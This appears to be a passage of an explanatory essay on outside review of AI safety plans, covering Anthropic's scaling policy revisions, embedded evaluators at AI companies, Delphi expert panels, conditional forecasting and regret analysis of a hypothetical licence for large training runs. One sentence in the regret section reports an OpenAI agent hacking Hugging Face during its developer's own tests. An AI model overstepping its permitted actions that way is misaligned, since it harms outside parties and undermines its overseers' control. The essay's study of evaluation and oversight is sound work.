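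Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is plausible, but Anthropic's case depends on it, and a red team could have challenged it. For example, a public pause by a leading company might persuade a government to restrain the others. Whether the new promises apply depends on how advanced and how safe Anthropic's rivals are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

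The public record doesn't show whether outsiders reviewed this change before Anthropic adopted it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The policy doesn't require outside review. The changelog names no outside reviewer of version 3.0, though Anthropic may have consulted people privately. The outside check that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers only whether it followed its own procedures.

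Soon after publication, readers found a problem with one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or only that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, then revised the threshold again in July. The threshold helps determine when outside review is compulsory, so an outside reader would have been most useful before the policy took effect.

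Critics also disagreed about the change itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argued that it was better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had always intended to keep revising the policy, which makes the change less surprising but also makes regular outside review of revisions more valuable.

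### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The best argument for Anthropic's arrangement is that it worked at least twice. METR's questions led to the discovery of a mistake about training and a miscounted survey answer, and both discoveries depended on private information. California's SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, so without Anthropic's cooperation there might have been no outside reviewer.

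But Anthropic selects its reviewers, as Team B's sponsors did, and decides what to show them. Its policy has some sensible rules against conflicts of interest. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing its review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers also should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. Read literally, that rule would allow an organisation that earns most of its income from those companies.

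Paying for outside evaluation is difficult because the funding can create a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluations by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators who work inside AI companies shouldn't have other significant business with those companies. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would avoid the conflict but limit the work to what donors will support.

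The pool of qualified reviewers is small. METR wrote all three reviews and has investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If its staff share a blind spot, reviews of several companies could miss the same problems. METR also said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI might automate dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity before it automated AI research. Anthropic now allows different specialists to review different parts of a report, which should help.

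Thirty days is also a short time. Two of METR's reviews took about twice as long from start to publication, and one of those covered only one section. A reviewer with a month to assess a whole Risk Report would probably have to skip the interviews and other checks that METR already found difficult.

Under the plan to license large training runs, the licensing office could choose a reviewer for each application and pay them from licence fees. The developer would have no say in who reviewed its application. The office would have to wait for the findings before granting a licence, and a two-month wait would give developers a good reason to complain. The office could shorten the wait by having reviewers start while the developer was still preparing its application.

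### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators still had no uniform rules and had much less power than the companies they assessed.

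Anthropic announced its first detailed terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Because evaluators are in short supply, they may work for several companies, and this limits what each one can see.

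METR has also gained more freedom to publish. During the two reviews in 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. It never did, and METR only had to reword one minor point to protect confidential information. METR could also tell the public that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review was never published. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. Several companies had already given METR similar freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that METR warned was not designed to provide robust accountability.

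Working inside the company should make it easier for the evaluators to question staff and raise problems while a decision is still open, but they may grow used to the company's assumptions, especially if they stay for years. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for regulators with legal powers, while METR can only publish what it finds and depends on Anthropic to let it stay.

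Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 Risk Report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the same blogger,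 thezvi, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A contract could list the subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and protect anyone who discusses those subjects with them.

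## Expert panels, conditional forecasts and tests against many futures

METR's staff at Anthropic can test a model and question the people who built it. But reviewers of a ten-year plan have no finished product to examine, so they often seek numerical estimates. They can have a panel of experts rate the plan's measures, ask forecasters how likely a disaster is with and without the plan, or calculate how the plan would do in many futures. Numbers make disagreements easier to see, but readers can mistake a guess for a measurement.

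### How a Delphi panel works

In a Delphi study, the organisers question a group of experts several times and share the group's answers between rounds without revealing who gave which. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the feedback shows experts arguments they had missed.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered online in three rounds:

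1. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about and could explain their reasons. To rate severity, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.
2. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers and read the written reasons without names. They could then change their own ratings.
3. In November, they saw the October results and could revise their ratings again.

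Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. They also used five-point scales to rate who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. The researchers counted such a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% equaled the median.

A panel on the plan to license large training runs could work the same way. Suppose most members expect the office to find enough experts, but one who has recruited engineers for a ministry puts the chance at 20% because industry paid three times as much. In the next round, the others can consider her experience without knowing how senior she is.

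*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Rowe and Wright, compared the method with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi beat a simple statistical combination of people's separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat groups that talked freely in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. There was no consistent evidence that it beat other structured methods, so a ministry without time for three rounds may lose little by choosing a quicker one. These counts don't measure how large the advantage was. Researchers can score only questions with known answers, and few questions about a long-range AI plan have those.

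*Delphi Critique* is much harsher. It cites considerable evidence that experts' answers are indistinguishable from lay people's in most cases, and attributes the apparent consensus to group suggestion. Organisers can partly check for group suggestion by reading the reasons experts give for changing their minds. If many experts move towards the median without mentioning a new argument, they have probably followed the majority.

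### Panels on AI governance measures

Drafters usually want to know whether particular measures would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed specialists on this question before the EU's Code of Practice was finished. Of the 303 people invited, 76 took part. Each rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Unlike a Delphi, the survey had only one round, so the experts could not revise their ratings after seeing other people's.

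| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Advance registration of large training runs | 32–46% |

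The last row is discouraging for the licensing plan because no measure had less support against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the kind of disaster the plan should prevent. But a licence is stronger than registration because the office can refuse it. In that respect it is closer to the limits that trigger a halt, which had more support.

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to imagine each measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator. This kept the answers comparable but excluded several problems that could make the licensing plan fail, such as an office that can't hire experts. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so the survey may have missed practical obstacles. The percentages show how many experts expected a measure to be effective, not how much risk they thought it would remove.

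Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, did ask about enforcement. In mid-2024 they ran a Policy Delphi, a version of the method that aims to map disagreements instead of producing a consensus, with 29 European experts. Of these experts, 84% rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important for keeping the EU's AI Act from becoming outdated, the highest share for any option. Only 61% said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI. The emphasis on enforcement looks sensible now that the EU has postponed many of the Act's duties, partly because national authorities and technical standards were not ready.

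The experts often wanted things they didn't expect to happen. While 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, only 28% thought it was likely. About half wanted governments to severely restrict ever larger models over safety concerns in the next few years, but 82% thought this was unlikely or were neutral. A panel that rated only the merits of the licensing plan would therefore miss doubts about whether ministers would support it.

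Ojanen and colleagues' panel also had few industry members, two in the first round and one in the second. Only 12 people answered both questionnaires. The second questionnaire contained mostly new questions and didn't include the full results of the first, so the study lacks the repeated revision that distinguishes a standard Delphi from a survey. With about 20 answers to each question, one person's answer accounts for roughly five percentage points of the result.

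A panel's results can also help reviewers find gaps in existing rules. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the sectors that the 272 Delphi experts considered vulnerable with those that American federal documents on AI cover. Reviewers could use the same comparison to find sectors that a draft leaves out, although experts' concern about a sector doesn't prove that a new law would help it.

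### From ratings to probabilities

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for ratings and also for the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing one if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Of the 24 risks, 18 reached at least 10% without new measures, and five stayed above 10% with those efforts.

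These figures can't be combined into a total without knowing how the risks are correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single event would trigger all of them, the chance would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

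The fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of any particular plan either. The researchers described the "pragmatic" efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined licences and another voluntary testing. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work.

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if a given plan is carried out, and is more useful when the condition is specific. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study that used specific conditions. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%,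 which rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that when the experts also considered measures such as safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, their estimates fell almost to the starting level. By then, AI models already had some of the abilities that the forecasts treated as hypothetical. This result is more useful to a drafter than a general forecast about AI risk because it concerns specific measures that a law could require.

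### Multiplying a plan's assumptions

Forecasters can start on the licensing plan by putting a probability on each of its five assumptions. The figures here are invented.

| Assumption | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| The office can detect large runs | 80% |
| The threshold tracks danger | 60% |
| Firms do not relocate | 75% |
| The office can hire experts | 70% |
| Ministers will back a refusal | 70% |

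Each assumption is more likely than not to hold. But if they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 18%.

The five assumptions probably aren't independent. An office with experts is better at spotting hidden training runs. Suppose it has a 95% chance of detecting them with experts and a 45% chance without. Its overall chance is still 80%, but the chance that it has both experts and reliable detection is 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%, instead of the 56% implied by independence. Ministers are also more likely to back a refusal if firms aren't leaving. If they would back one 85% of the time when firms stay and 25% when firms leave, the chance that both assumptions hold is about 64%, instead of 52.5%. After these two corrections, the chance that all five hold is about 25%.

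Correlation can also lower the total. A lower threshold gives more firms a reason to leave, so relocation could become more likely if the threshold assumption holds. If forecasters don't know how the assumptions are related, the total could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, the lowest of the five figures in the table. They can avoid this problem by taking the assumptions in order and estimating the probability of each, given that all the earlier ones hold.

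The next step is to compare the risk with and without the law. Suppose that without the law there is a 10% chance that an AI model helps to cause mass casualties within ten years, and that with the law the chance is 3% if all five assumptions hold and 9% if any of them fails. If there is a 25% chance that all five hold, the risk with the law is 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 9% = 7.5%, so the law removes a quarter of the risk. Using 18% instead of 25% would raise the result only to 7.9%.

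The estimate for a partial failure has a larger effect. Suppose firms that moved abroad became less careful, raising the risk to 11% whenever an assumption failed. The law would then reduce the overall risk only from 10% to 9%. Reviewers should therefore ask what happens if the plan partly fails, as well as how likely it is to work.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of the plan's effect

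Forecasters who estimate the risk "if the law passes" may give an answer very different from 7.5%, even if they agree with every step of that calculation. Legislators are more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous, so the law's passage is evidence of danger.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI develops in an alarming way and a 70% chance that it doesn't:

| | Alarming development | Calm development |
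|---|---|---|
| Chance of this development | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without the law | 24% | 4% |
| Risk with the law | 18% | 3% |

The law removes a quarter of the risk in both columns. Averaged over the two, it lowers the risk from 10% to 7.5%, as before. But the chance that AI is developing in an alarming way is 63% if the law passes and 10% if it doesn't. An accurate forecaster would therefore put the risk at 12.5% if the law passes and 5.9% if it doesn't. A minister who mistook this difference for the law's effect would think the law doubled the risk, and might abandon a good plan.

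The bias can also make a plan look better than it is. Eli Lifland's estimates for Plan A assume that the United States attempts it, and a government willing to do that would probably be more careful about AI in other ways. Organisers can reduce the bias by asking forecasters to keep everything else the same, for example by imagining that a coin toss breaks a tie in the legislature. They can also ask for separate forecasts for alarming and calm developments, as in the table.

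### How accurate are the experts?

The Forecasting Research Institute checked some forecasts against the results of a laboratory trial in which the organisation Active Site tested how access to language models affected people's practical laboratory skills. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, forecast the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology did.

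Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful. This is another conditional forecast that doesn't describe an effect, because the trial would only reveal how capable AI had become, not cause the outbreak.

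The forecasts moved much closer together after people saw both the results and one another's estimates. The forecasters may have learned from the evidence, or they may have been reluctant to stand out, as *Delphi Critique* would suggest. A single trial also can't establish who is better at forecasting the effects of a law over ten years.

An AI specialist may overestimate the chance of disaster and also underestimate how fast AI will improve. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its own panel was probably underestimating AI progress. That mistake would be especially harmful to the licensing plan, because developers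 might learn to train dangerous models below the threshold years before the drafters expected.

Averaging also hides why people disagree. As a remedy, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. They might look for a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute organised such an exercise between AI risk sceptics and people worried about AI, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

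Even a good crux may not lead the two sides to agree. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and a worrier puts it at 40%. They agree to watch whether an AI can run a research laboratory by 2028. The sceptic thinks this is 10% likely and would raise her estimate to 12% if it happened. The worrier thinks it is 80% likely and would lower his estimate to 16% if it didn't happen.

To be consistent, the worrier must raise their estimate to 46% if the AI succeeds, and the sceptic must lower theirs to about 1% if it fails. The gap between them would shrink from 38 points to 15 after a failure, but only to 34 after a success. A reviewer could still use the question as a signpost, since both sides would learn something from the answer.

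### Regret in many futures

If experts can't agree on probabilities, reviewers can look for a plan that does reasonably well whichever expert is right. This is the aim of robust decision making, which *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts with planning for a single forecast. Planners who need a single forecast may never agree on one. If they do, they may become overconfident, and their plan may fail when the future turns out differently.

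Robust decision making usually involves these steps:

1. Analysts list the possible plans and the uncertain facts that matter to them, such as how much compute a dangerous model needs.
2. They build a computer model that estimates how each plan would do under any combination of those facts.
3. They run it for hundreds or thousands of combinations without first deciding which is likeliest. This step is known as exploratory modelling.
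4. They look for what the failures have in common.
5. They change the plan to prevent those failures, or choose signposts that would warn of them.

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 100 for three policies in four futures, with the regret in brackets.

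| Policy | Gradual progress that needs much compute | Fast progress that needs much compute | Dangerous models need little compute | Progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License large training runs | 90 (0) | 70 (0) | 20 (45) | 40 (50) | 50 |
| Test every model before release | 75 (15) | 60 (10) | 65 (0) | 65 (25) | 25 |
| Require disclosure only | 60 (30) | 15 (55) | 40 (25) | 90 (0) | 55 |

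Suppose gradual progress is the most likely future. Licensing is the best policy for that future, but testing is the most robust because it never scores more than 25 points below the best policy in any future.

Weighting the futures by probability could still favour licensing. If the four futures have chances of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, licensing has an average score of 74 and testing has 70. But if the chance of gradual progress falls to 50% and the chance that dangerous models need little compute rises to 20%, testing has the higher average, 69 to 67. Two sensible forecasters could easily differ by that much. The largest regret doesn't depend on their probabilities, so it is useful when they can't agree.

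Which policy is most robust depends on which futures the analysts include. They might add one in which an AI causes harm during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agent did when it hacked Hugging Face. Testing before release would come too late and might score 15, while disclosure might score 20. Licensing might score 80, because the office can set security conditions before training starts. The largest regret for testing would then be 65, and licensing would become the most robust policy, with a largest regret of 50. Outsiders can improve this kind of analysis just by suggesting a future that the analysts overlooked.

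Drafters can also use such a table to repair a plan. Licensing does worst when progress stalls, because firms keep paying for a system that nobody needs. A clause that ended the licences after five years unless the legislature renewed them could remove much of that regret.

### Futures that others have written

Drafters who can't build a computer model can start from published scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants policymakers to stress-test their policies against its scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

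In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest and progress levels off by late 2026. In the pleasant ending, people have time to get used to cheap, useful tools. In the other, one last enormous training run succeeds, and a rival company releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Researchers remove its safeguards, and criminals use the altered copies in a wave of automated hacking. In "Big AI", a few companies supply the AI agents that people depend on, and in one ending even governments can't challenge those companies.

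The hacking story is a useful test of the licensing plan. In it, governments ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the plan's, but only after the damage is done. A licensing office could have forbidden publication in advance. But the company had built safeguards that worked at first, so the office would have had to guess that somebody would break them within months.

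CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. Its staff discarded the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into a few stories. They also asked outside experts to look for blind spots.

They left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, not because these futures were unlikely. That is reasonable for a short set of scenarios, but it would be a problem in a regret table. A drafter who tested a ban on open models against these scenarios would never see a future in which the ban did only harm.

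The scenarios also need updating, because CFG stopped adding new developments in April 2025. By autumn 2026, AI progress had not levelled off as "Plateau" describes. It may still stall, so a reviewer could move the scenario's slowdown to a later date.

CFG's scenarios are finished. Two ideas from 2026 are more ambitious but are still proposals. One is open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures and let policy groups search for the ones where their plans fail. The other is Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry, which would test how well different organisations' plans fit together.

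A public authority would maintain the registry along with a library of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant emergency, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. A company could promise more than it intended to do, so Mengesha suggests financial bonds that the company would lose if it failed to act.

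For example, the licensing office might plan on cloud companies shutting down an unlicensed training run within a day, while the companies plan to wait for a court order. If both had filed their plans, the authority could point out the conflict, and the drafters could give the office the power to order an immediate shutdown before it needed one.
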